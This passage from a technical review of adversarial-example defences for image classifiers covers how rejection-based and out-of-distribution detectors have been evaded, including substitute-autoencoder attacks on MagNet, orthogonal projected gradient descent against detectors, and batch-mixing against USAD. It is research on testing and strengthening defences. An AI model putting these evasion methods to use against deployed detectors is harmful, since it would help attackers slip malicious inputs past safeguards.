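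Each cell in the table gives the accuracy under the variable-step attack and then under standard PGD. Rejections count as correct. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the attacks could change an image by a Euclidean distance of at most 1.5 for MNIST, 0.2 for CIFAR-10 and 1.0 for ImageNet10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes.

| System | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 20% / 25% | 42% / 38% | 23% / 24% |
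| NR | 60% / 82% | 46% / 43% | 41% / 43% |
| NR with FADER | 59% / 84% | 46% / 40% | 40% / 51% |
| DNR | 71% / 100% | 53% / 95% | 55% / 58% |
| DNR with FADER | 62% / 74% | 45% / 40% | 55% / 56% |

DNR looked almost perfect against standard PGD, but the variable-step attack fooled it on 29% of MNIST images and 47% of CIFAR-10 images. On CIFAR-10, however, standard PGD was the stronger attack against every system except DNR, so a careful evaluator would run both attacks and keep the more successful one for each image.

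The CIFAR-10 gains are also small for a defence that rejects 10% of clean images. If the undefended network rejected a random tenth of its inputs, its accuracy under the stronger attack would rise from 38% to about 44%. NR reached 43%, and both FADER versions reached 40%. Only DNR beat random rejection, at 53%, but attacks were also most likely to stall on it. On the other two datasets, all four defences clearly beat random rejection.

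On CIFAR-10, FADER cut the time DNR took to classify 5,000 images from 16.9 to 4.9 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for the undefended network. It also reduced DNR's reference points from 25,555 to 1,000 and their memory from 311 MB to 22 MB. Accuracy on clean images fell from 91.3% to 89.2%.

Crecchi and colleagues describe the fast versions as about as robust as the originals, but for DNR on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the table shows a drop of eight or nine percentage points under the variable-step attack. FADER may have made DNR weaker, or only easier to attack properly. Standard PGD did far better against the FADER version than against the original, which suggests that the FADER version's gradients are more useful to an attacker.

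### The indicators of attack failure

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, looked for a systematic way to recognise a failed attack. Four of the seven authors (Sotgiu, Demontis, Biggio and Roli) had also written the DNR paper. Another, Nicholas Carlini, was a co-inventor of the C&W attack. They propose six warning signs:

- **Unavailable gradients:** the gradient is exactly zero, or the program can't compute it.
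- **Unstable predictions:** the loss changes by 10% or more on average under tiny random changes to the input, so the gradient is a poor guide.
- **Silent success:** the attack finds an adversarial example on the way but returns a later point that fails.
- **Incomplete optimisation:** the loss is still improving when the attack stops.
- **Transfer failure:** the attack fools a substitute model but not the full defence.
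- **Unconstrained attack failure:** the attack fails even with no limit on the size of the change.

To detect incomplete optimisation, they record the lowest loss found so far, $\hat L^{(i)}$, after each step $i$ and compute how much of the total improvement came in the last $k$ of $n$ steps:

$$D(x)=\frac{\lvert\hat L^{(n)}-\hat L^{(n-k)}\rvert}{\max_i\hat L^{(i)}-\min_i\hat L^{(i)}}$$

The indicator fires if $D(x)$ is at least 1% with $k=10$. If a 50-step attack improved at a constant rate, $D(x)$ would be 20%.

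The unconstrained test relies on the same argument as the objection to the SPRITZ-1.5C results. If an attack fails even though it can change the input by any amount, its search missed an adversarial example that exists.

### DNR under a better attack

Pintor and colleagues attacked DNR with PGD on 100 CIFAR-10 images, changing each pixel by at most 8/255. They took 50 steps and used the raw gradient instead of its sign. DNR still correctly labelled or rejected 75% of the attacked images (its robust accuracy).

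The attack triggered two indicators. It had not converged on any of the images, and on average about 7% of the improvement came in the last ten steps. The unconstrained attack also failed on all ten images tested, because the search got stuck in the rejection class.

They increased the number of steps and changed the loss so that the attack no longer tried to lower the rejection class's score. With both changes, robust accuracy fell to 3%. They report only this combined result, so it isn't clear how much each change contributed.

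AutoPGD, a standard attack that adjusts its own step size, did just as well, reducing robust accuracy to 2% with the usual cross-entropy loss. It reduced accuracy only to 20% with another common loss, the difference of logits ratio. That loss divides one gap between class scores by another, and it breaks down on DNR because the scores are nearly equal for images unlike the training data.

DNR's settings may explain why the scores are so close together. In the CIFAR-10 version that Crecchi and colleagues built, the combiner's penalty parameter is $10^{-4}$, which in a standard SVM caps each support vector's weight at 0.0001. With about 1,000 training images per class, a class's own images can raise its score by at most about 0.1. The gradients are therefore small too, so an attack that multiplies the raw gradient by a fixed step size hardly changes the image. PGD normally avoids this by using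 only the gradient's sign. But standard PGD in the FADER tests also had a normalised step and still left DNR at 95%, so small gradients can't be the only cause.

For comparison, Pintor and colleagues measured 0% for an undefended network and 48% for an adversarially trained one. Both networks differed in design from the one behind DNR, but the gap between DNR's 3% and 48% is too large for that alone to explain. If the re-tested DNR still rejected 10% of clean images, an undefended network that rejected 10% of images at random would have scored higher than DNR, at about 10%.

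### How far the re-test corrects the original

Pintor and colleagues say their starting attack follows the original evaluation, but it differs from the attack in the DNR paper. Sotgiu and colleagues searched for the best step size at every step, while the re-test started with a fixed one. The formula in the DNR paper already left out the rejection class, so changing the loss in the re-test seems to have restored part of the original attack.

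The limits on the change also differ. The DNR paper limited its Euclidean length, whereas the re-test limited the change to each pixel. Changing every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74, nearly nine times the 0.2 at which Crecchi and colleagues measured 53%. The drop from 75% to 3% shows how much a badly run attack can overstate robustness, but given these differences, it doesn't show by how much the original curves overstated DNR's.

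The 3% result does not depend on any of this, because every success is an altered image that DNR accepted under the wrong label, however the attack found it. DNR offers almost no protection when each pixel can change by up to 8/255.

Sotgiu and colleagues had followed much of the usual advice. They wrote an attack for their own defence, using full knowledge of how it worked, and increased $\varepsilon$ until the defence broke. They also warned that if accuracy stays above zero at very large $\varepsilon$, the attack is probably failing. This check is weak because an attack that eventually succeeds at a large $\varepsilon$ may still miss many adversarial examples at a smaller one. A defender's adaptive attack therefore needs testing too, and for this family of defences the first thing to check is whether the attack gets stuck among rejected inputs. Running an unconstrained attack on ten images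 takes little time.

Pintor and colleagues stress that passing such checks doesn't prove that a classifier is robust, because the indicators cover only known kinds of failure. A warning also doesn't show that the reported accuracy is far off. The unconstrained attack also failed on some images for six other published classifiers, including several well-regarded ones, but Pintor and colleagues did not go on to find stronger attacks on them.

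The re-test shares authors with the original paper, so it was not independent. The overlap makes the result more credible in one way, since these researchers had no obvious reason to make their own defence look weak. It also suggests that the original problem was more the difficulty of debugging an attack than unwillingness to try one.

### Deep-RBF networks

NR and DNR both leave the network's features unchanged. Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018), in *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*, trained the features and the distance-based classifier together. Their network computes features $f(x)$ and then a distance to each class:

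$$d_k(x)=\lVert A_k^{\top}f(x)+b_k\rVert_p^p$$

Training adjusts the matrix $A_k$ and the vector $b_k$ along with the rest of the network. The system picks the class with the smallest distance and rejects the input if that distance exceeds a threshold $T$. For each training image with true class $y$, the loss is

$$d_y(x)+\sum_{j\ne y}\max\bigl(0,\lambda-d_j(x)\bigr)$$

This pulls the image towards its own class and pushes it at least $\lambda$ away from every other class.

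Habib Zadeh and colleagues want each class to occupy a small, finite region of the feature space, but their most accurate version doesn't guarantee this. It has ten features, which each $A_k$ reduces to two numbers. The features can therefore change in at least eight independent directions without affecting $d_k$, so the region accepted for each class is unbounded, like the slab in the 1-vs-set machine. Using all ten features with equal weight gives a closed region, but it lowered accuracy on MNIST from 99.2% to 98.4%.

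They tested the two-number version on 100 MNIST digits with three attacks from a standard software package at its default settings: FGSM, an iterative version of it, and a gradient attack that uses the gradient itself instead of its sign. For each digit, they aimed each attack at all nine wrong classes in turn, and the table shows how many it reached on average. The percentages are accuracies on clean digits after rejection, and "noise" means the researchers added random noise to the training images.

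| Network | FGSM | Iterative attack | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.80 | 1.03 | 0.66 |
| Ordinary, noise | 2.18 | 1.16 | 1.32 |
| Deep-RBF, 98% | 0.79 | 3.93 | 0.60 |
| Deep-RBF, 98%, noise | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Deep-RBF, 95%, noise | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

When trained without noise, the deep-RBF network at 98% accuracy was much easier to fool with the iterative attack than the ordinary network. It was clearly harder to fool only after training with noise, especially when the threshold was strict enough to lower clean accuracy to 95%.

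The attacks look weak. On the ordinary network, one step of FGSM reached more classes than the iterative attack. FGSM's successful changes were about six times as large, so the iterative attack may have stopped at changes that were too small. When the researchers instead designed the attacks only to lower the true class's confidence, most of the altered digits were rejected. Those attacks were not designed to avoid rejection, so their failure is little evidence of how the defense would perform against an attacker who tries to avoid it.

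L-BFGS, which searches for the smallest successful change, could often reach the chosen class. Among networks trained with noise, the typical change per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.075 for the ordinary network and 0.116 for the deep-RBF network at 98% accuracy. Habib Zadeh and colleagues note that some of the altered digits had come to look like the target digit, which would fool people too. That is a good sign for the defence, but the typical change for the same deep-RBF network was smaller, at 0.108, with the stricter 95% threshold. Any digit that fools the network at the stricter threshold also fools it at the looser one, so the smallest successful change can't be larger at the looser threshold. Unless the two averages cover different sets of successful attacks, L-BFGS missed smaller changes that would have worked.

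## What adaptive attacks have done to other detectors

Other detectors have also failed under better attacks, as Deep Neural Rejection did. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner attacked ten recently published detectors of adversarial images and evaded all of them. Six were much less effective than researchers had believed, even against an attack not designed to evade them. When they designed the attack to evade each detector, five of the ten added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

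One of the ten detectors shows that requiring several models to agree can lead to rejecting most clean images. It ran a linear SVM on the features of each network layer and accepted an image only if every SVM accepted it. The first SVM alone flagged 62% of attacked handwritten digits, but also 37% of clean ones. The full chain flagged 92% of clean digits and 98% of clean CIFAR-10 images.

### Models of normal data

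The detector closest to a one-class partner estimates how densely the training data cover the neighbourhood of an input:

$$\mathrm{KDE}(x)=\frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s\in X_t}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h(x)-h(s)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

$h(x)$ is the output of the network's last hidden layer, $t$ is the class the network chose, and $X_t$ is the set of training images of that class. This is the kernel sum of a one-class SVM with equal weights on all the training images. The detector rejects $x$ if the sum is too low, so each class has a closed region in the feature space.

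On CIFAR-10, the detector failed even against an attack that wasn't designed to evade it. The attacked image had a higher density than the original in 80% of cases, so the attack had usually moved the image's features into a dense region of the wrong class. Melis and colleagues' "indistinguishable" examples also lie in such regions, so enclosing each class in a closed region can't exclude them.

On MNIST the detector caught the ordinary attack, so Carlini and Wagner started from an ordinary adversarial example and added a penalty that disappeared only when the example's density exceeded that of half the training images. This got past the detector, but the average Euclidean length of the change rose from 2.05 to 3.81. If pixel values span a range of 1, the typical change per pixel rose from 19 grey levels to 35, which people begin to notice. The detector therefore made evasion harder. Keeping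 its training data secret didn't add to this, because an attacker who estimated the density from separate data, about a twentieth as much as the defender had, needed no more distortion.

Another detector measured how far an image deviates in directions in which normal images hardly vary. It seemed to work on MNIST, where attacked digits deviated more, but mainly because the border pixels of an MNIST digit are nearly always 0 and the attacks had made them slightly positive. CIFAR-10 images have no such border, and the detector found no difference there. On MNIST, the detector also missed an attack that changed digits only in the directions in which normal digits vary.

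*MagNet*, by Meng and Chen (2017), guards a classifier with autoencoders trained only on normal images. It rejects images with a high reconstruction error. For images that pass, it gives the classifier a reconstruction instead of the original, which is meant to remove any small disturbance the first check missed. Meng and Chen assumed an attacker who knows the classifier and knows that MagNet is in use, but doesn't have its autoencoders. They did not claim that MagNet would stop an attacker with perfect knowledge.

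That attacker can train substitutes. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017), Carlini and Wagner trained 32 autoencoders of their own and looked for a small change that beat all of them:

$$\min_{x'}\;\lVert x'-x\rVert^2+c\sum_j \ell\bigl(R_j(x')\bigr)+d\sum_j\max\bigl(D_j(x')-\tau_j,\,0\bigr)$$

$R_j(x')$ is the image as rebuilt by autoencoder $j$, and $\ell$ is small when the classifier gives that image the wrong label the attacker wants. $D_j$ is the detector's score and $\tau_j$ is its threshold. The substitutes rejected 1% of normal images, while the real MagNet rejected only 0.1%, so an image that passed the substitutes had some margin against the real MagNet's looser threshold.

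The attack succeeded against the real system 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. MagNet raised the average change from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. On the same assumption about pixel values, 0.45 is a typical change of about two grey levels per pixel.

Carlini and Wagner also attacked APE-GAN, a similar defence that cleans up images without rejecting any, and again succeeded every time. The attack found changes that the cleaning step made worse, so the cleaned-up images were further from the originals than the attacked images were (5.8 against 4.3).

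### Attacks on the features

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) introduced OpenMax, which replaces a network's softmax layer and adds an "unknown" class. OpenMax stores the average score vector of each known class and uses an input's distance from these averages to set the unknown class's probability. Bendale and Boult reported that it rejected unrecognisable images that softmax had confidently labelled, and that it also helped with adversarial images. But they had made these images by attacking the softmax network, so they tested OpenMax only against transferred attacks.

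Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, attacked OpenMax directly. Their method changes an image until its score vector $z(x)$ is close to a chosen target $t$, by following the gradient of $\tfrac12\lVert t-z(x)\rVert^2$. They tried two kinds of target. One had a score of 100 for the desired class and −100 for all the others. The other was the desired class's average score vector, which OpenMax itself uses for comparison. They started from twelve images, four of them unrecognisable, and aimed each at all of the roughly 1,000 other classes. The table gives the range of success rates over the twelve images.

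| Target | Softmax | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme scores | 99–100% | 64.5–91% |
| Class average | 95–100% | 94.7–100% |

An attack that aims for scores like 100 and −100 can overshoot the region OpenMax accepts, because no training image has such scores. The same can happen with the 1.5-class combiner. When the attack aimed for a class's average scores instead, OpenMax was no harder to fool than softmax. OpenMax correctly called images of random noise unknown, but changes too small to see were enough to get them classified as about 95% of the classes.

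A stricter threshold might have helped, because the attack could leave OpenMax with a low probability for the wrong label. In one case, OpenMax classified an image as a stingray with 92.2% probability before the attack and as a goldfish with only 28.9% after it. But the attack stopped as soon as the label changed, so the experiment doesn't show how much higher the probability could have gone. Boult worked on both OpenMax and the attack, so this is another case where a designer helped break his own defence.

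### Fooling the classifier and the detector at once

An attack on a guarded classifier has two goals, and progress towards one can undo progress towards the other. Carlini and Wagner's way around this in several of their ten attacks was to treat the detector as one more class:

$$G(x)_i=\begin{cases}Z_F(x)_i & \text{if } i\le N\\[2pt] \bigl(Z_D(x)+1\bigr)\,\max_j Z_F(x)_j & \text{if } i=N+1\end{cases}$$

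$Z_F(x)$ is the vector of the classifier's scores for its $N$ classes, and $Z_D(x)$ is positive when the detector flags the image. When the detector flags an image, $G$ gives class $N+1$ the highest score, provided the classifier's highest score is positive. Otherwise, $G$ returns the classifier's answer. An ordinary attack on $G$ that reaches one of the first $N$ classes has therefore fooled both the classifier and the detector. Against a separate neural network trained to recognise attacked digits, this attack always succeeded, with an average change of 2.31 instead of 2.05.

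The same method did not defeat a detector that uses dropout, which still caught 60% of the attacked images. This detector runs the classifier 30 times, randomly switching off different units each time, and flags the image if the answers vary too much. Carlini and Wagner traced the problem to the variance score, which depends on probabilities that can differ by several orders of magnitude, so no single weight balanced fooling the classifier against evading the detector. They then attacked several randomised copies of the classifier together, so that all would agree on the wrong answer, and succeeded 98% of the time.

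The dropout detector was still the best of the ten. It raised the average change attackers had to make to an image to 3.68 on MNIST and about fivefold, to 1.1, on CIFAR-10, although the change on CIFAR-10 was still invisible. But an evaluator who had stopped after the first attack would have concluded that it caught most adversarial examples.

The more common approach is to add the two goals together with a weight $\lambda$, which can go wrong when the goals conflict. Suppose the gradient for fooling the classifier is $a=(1,0)$ and the gradient for evading the detector is $b=(-0.8,\,0.6)$. A small step along $a+\lambda b$ makes progress against the classifier only if $\lambda$ is below 1.25, and against the detector only if $\lambda$ is above 0.8. If $b$ were ten times smaller, $\lambda$ would have to be between 8 and 12.5. Both gradients change as the image changes, so a weight that works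 at the start of an attack may fail later.

Bryniarski, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, avoid the weight by pursuing one goal at a time. While the classifier is still right, the attack steps along

$$a-\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}\,b$$

which is $a$ without the part that would affect the detector. In the example this is $(0.36,\,0.48)$. A small step in that direction still makes progress against the classifier and leaves the detector's score almost unchanged. Once the classifier is wrong, $a$ and $b$ swap roles.

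Bryniarski and colleagues used this attack on four leading detectors. It reduced the accuracy of the defended classifiers to 0%, and the detectors caught none of the attacked images. But the attack needs usable gradients. The formula gives no step if $a$ and $b$ point in exactly opposite directions, and the attack has no direction to follow where a gradient vanishes, as in the rejection regions of Deep Neural Rejection.

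### Training a detector against its own attackers

One response is to train the detector on attacks aimed at it. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* describes this as a game in which the attacker changes the image to raise the detector's loss and the defender changes the detector to lower it. Yin, Kolouri and Rohde (2019), in *GAT*, had already built such a system with one detector per class. The detector $d_k$ learns to tell clean images of class $k$ from attacked images of all the other classes:

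$$\min_{\theta_k}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\notin k}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}L\bigl(d_k(x+\delta),0\bigr)\Bigr]+\mathbb{E}_{x\in k}\Bigl[L\bigl(d_k(x),1\bigr)\Bigr]$$

$L$ is the loss, $\theta_k$ are the detector's weights, and PGD approximates the inner maximum. When the classifier labels an image as class $k$, the system runs $d_k$ on the image and rejects it if $d_k$ doesn't also assign it to class $k$. A second version drops the classifier and picks the class whose detector gives the highest score.

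This has the same layout as a classifier with a one-class model for each class, but one-class models are trained without attacks, while $d_k$ is trained at every step on a new attack against itself. The detectors learned something meaningful about their classes, because when Yin and colleagues attacked $d_k$, visual features of class $k$ appeared in the image, and sometimes the result was a valid example of the class.

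They reported that an attacker needed an average change of 5.65 on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.68 and 1.1 for the dropout detector. They also measured the AUC of individual detectors under PGD with various step sizes and numbers of steps. This is a sensible check on each detector, but it can overstate the robustness of the whole system. With ten classes, an attacker who only wants a wrong answer can target any of nine detectors. If each had a 10% chance of failing on a given image, independently of the others, at least one would fail 61% of the time.

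Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen recent defences, including GAT, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Yin and colleagues now direct readers to that paper for a thorough evaluation of their method. All thirteen defences had come with adaptive evaluations by their designers. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have broken all of them, and concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

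*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is complete. The attacks in GAT's training loop are constructed before then, so resisting them is closer to doing well on training data than on test data.

### Hiding a novel input and disguising a familiar one

An out-of-distribution detector decides whether an input belongs to any of the classes in the training data. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an attacker can make it fail. A false familiarity attack makes a novel input look familiar, and a false novelty attack makes a familiar input look novel.

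Evasion is closer to false familiarity, because malware has to look like an ordinary file. False novelty is more useful for sabotage, because it could lock out a legitimate user or cause so many false alarms that the operator switches the detector off.

*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) tested both with PGD aimed at the detector's own score, changing each pixel by at most 8/255. The familiar images came from CIFAR-10 and the novel ones from eight other collections. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 0 means the detector ranks every novel image as more familiar than every familiar one.

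| Detector | No attack | Familiar images attacked | Novel images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, softmax confidence | 0.975 | 0.448 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| Vision transformer, OpenMax | 0.984 | 0.346 | 0.291 | 0.004 |
| Adversarially trained network, OpenMax | 0.821 | 0.613 | 0.648 | 0.415 |
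| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

The last column shows the most dramatic results, but it is the least realistic because attackers rarely control the legitimate inputs too. The column for attacked novel images matters most for evasion, and in it the Mahalanobis detector drops from nearly perfect to no better than guessing.

The kind of score seems to determine which attack is easier. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested softmax confidence and Mahalanobis distance on six networks, with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each serving as the familiar data. In all twelve cases, attacking the novel images damaged softmax confidence more than attacking the familiar images did, and the reverse held for Mahalanobis distance. This makes sense geometrically, because an attacker can raise the confidence just by making one class stand out. To lower the Mahalanobis distance, the attacker has to bring the features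 close to a class average, while almost any large move away from the averages will raise it. A closed region in feature space is therefore easier to leave than to enter. That helps a defender worried about evasion, but it wasn't enough here.

In a different setting, Enevoldsen and colleagues found the pattern for scores that require one class to stand out. They took a network that other researchers had trained on 20 classes of small photographs, treated 180 other classes as novel, and used the highest class score before softmax to measure familiarity. The AUC was 0.83 without an attack. An iterative attack that made novel images look familiar reduced it to 0.01, and one that made familiar images look novel reduced it to 0.06. With a single gradient step, the gap was wider, with AUCs of 0.12 and 0.34 respectively, although the second attack was also limited to smaller pixel changes. Both iterative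 attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.07, which is more than twice 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

The order reversed when the attacker applied the same single-step attack to every image without knowing which were novel. Raising every score left the ranking of the images mostly intact, while lowering every score disrupted it because the scores of familiar images fell further. This result matters little for evasion, since an attacker who sends malware already knows that it is malware.

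Earlier tests missed much of this weakness because they did not target the detector. OSAD, a network meant to resist attacks while recognising novel inputs, was originally tested only against attacks on its classifier. Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that such an attack left its detection AUC at 0.813, while an attack on the detection score reduced it to 0.544.

Their own detector, ATD, is a two-class model that separates familiar images from novel ones. It trains on attacked images of both kinds and on artificial features from a generator, and it uses the features of an adversarially trained network. Those features matter most. With both kinds of image attacked, ATD's AUC fell from 0.693 to 0.511 without adversarial training of the detector itself, and to 0.029 with features from an ordinary network. Melis and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about the iCub robot. ATD's results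 come from its designers, who used 100 attack steps on it and 10 on the other detectors.

### Detectors from 2026

By 2026, some developers routinely tested their detectors by attacking them directly. The table summarises three of these tests. All its figures come from the developers themselves, whereas outsiders had re-tested MagNet and GAT.

| Detector | Largest change per pixel | False positive rate | Result under attacks aimed at the detector |
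|---|---|---|---|
| Signature-guided verifier | 8/255 | About 5% of images | Accepts 51–57% of successful attacks (PGD) |
| GraphRectify | 8/255 | None reported | AUC of 0.877 |
| USAD | 4/255 | 5% of batches | Detects 82% of batches of 10 attacked images |

The verifier in *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) is a second copy of the classifier. The original stays fixed while the copy trains on images that fool both and produce internal activity typical of the wrong class (the "signature"). In use, the system rejects an image if the copy gives too little probability to the class the original chose.

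Vashagh and Razavi-Far also attacked four older kinds of detector, using each detector's own score. At least 97% of the attacks evaded detection, including those on a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which is also one of ENAD's three scores. The verifier is clearly better, and nearly all of the improvement comes from training against attacks. Without that training, the share of attacks accepted on CIFAR-10 rose from 53.8% to 99.8% in one comparison. The signatures slightly weakened detection, though they made the copy more accurate on clean images.

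But the copy is essentially an adversarially trained classifier, so the pair should be compared with such a classifier used alone. On CIFAR-10, nearly every attack on the fixed classifier succeeds, and the verifier rejects about 43% of the successful ones. Pintor and colleagues measured 48% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained network at the same limit. The verifier's attacker also had to reach a particular wrong class, which is harder than reaching any wrong class. The pair's advantage is probably its accuracy on clean images, where the original classifier is right 93% of the time and the copy 86%. At a false positive rate of 1%, which Carlini and Wagner recommend as a standard for comparison, the verifier catches only 22% of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10.

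An attack that limited the Euclidean length of the change to 3.0 did much better, getting past the verifier about 95% of the time on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN's house numbers, but only 38% of the time on STL-10, a set of larger photographs. Vashagh and Razavi-Far see this as a weakness against a different type of change, but the size of the change may explain much of it. On CIFAR-10, the 8/255 limit allows a length of at most 1.74, so a limit of 3.0 is considerably looser. On a 96-by-96 STL-10 photograph, the 8/255 limit allows a length of up to 5.2, so the 3.0 limit was the tighter one if the verifier received the photographs at full size.

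A detector that reads a network's internal features stops working when the operator replaces the network. *GraphRectify*, by the same two researchers, keeps most of the detector and trains only a small adapter for the new network. Averaged over three datasets, three replacement networks and four attacks, its AUC was 0.877, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch. Its accuracy at a fixed threshold was 70.8%. If clean and attacked images count equally, the false positive rate and the share of missed attacks add up to about 58%, so a version with the same accuracy and a 5% false positive rate would miss about 53% of attacks.

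The attacks on GraphRectify may also have been too weak. They add the classifier's loss and the detector's loss with equal weights, the approach that orthogonal projected gradient descent was designed to replace. In three of the four attacks, the classifier's loss can keep growing after the image is already misclassified, while the detector's term can only improve up to a limit, so the attack may mostly increase the classifier's loss. Suspiciously, the AUC was higher under an attack with 100 steps (0.912) than under FGSM's single step (0.836), although more steps should make evasion easier. Images that FGSM failed to get misclassified could explain part of the gap, but an orthogonal attack would be the obvious next test.

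Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, changed the task and test whole batches of images. Their detector compares a batch with a stored set of clean images and asks whether both could have come from the same source. One of its two statistics measures how spread out the features are:

$$V=\mathbb{E}\bigl[K(h(x),h(x))\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[K(h(x),h(x'))\bigr]$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are separate images from the same set. With an RBF kernel the first term is 1, so $V$ is low when the images have similar features and high when they don't. The other statistic measures how much the features of each image move when the detector adds random noise to it. To set the threshold, the detector repeatedly shuffles the clean images and the batch together, splits them at random and recalculates the statistics. This guarantees a false alarm rate of at most 5% per batch if the batch really does come from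 the same source as the stored images. A harmless change, such as a new camera, can also raise the alarm.

USAD detected every batch of 10 attacked images against ordinary PGD. When PGD was also optimized to keep USAD's statistics normal, USAD detected 81.8% of batches of 10 and 99.8% of batches of 20. Larger batches help the defender because an attacker can hide one image more easily than a whole group. But the alarm doesn't identify which images are attacks, and some of them may have already done damage by the time a batch is full.

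An attacker can also mix attacked images with clean ones. USAD detected 35% of batches in which 10 of 50 images were attacked with ordinary PGD, while the feature-spread statistic alone detected 78%. But that statistic is also easier to manipulate than the noise statistic. On batches of ten attacked images, the adaptive attack cut the feature-spread statistic's detection rate from 100% to 19% and the noise statistic's from 49% to 39%. An attacker who mixed in clean images and also kept the attacked images' features normal would therefore probably evade detection much more often than either result suggests.
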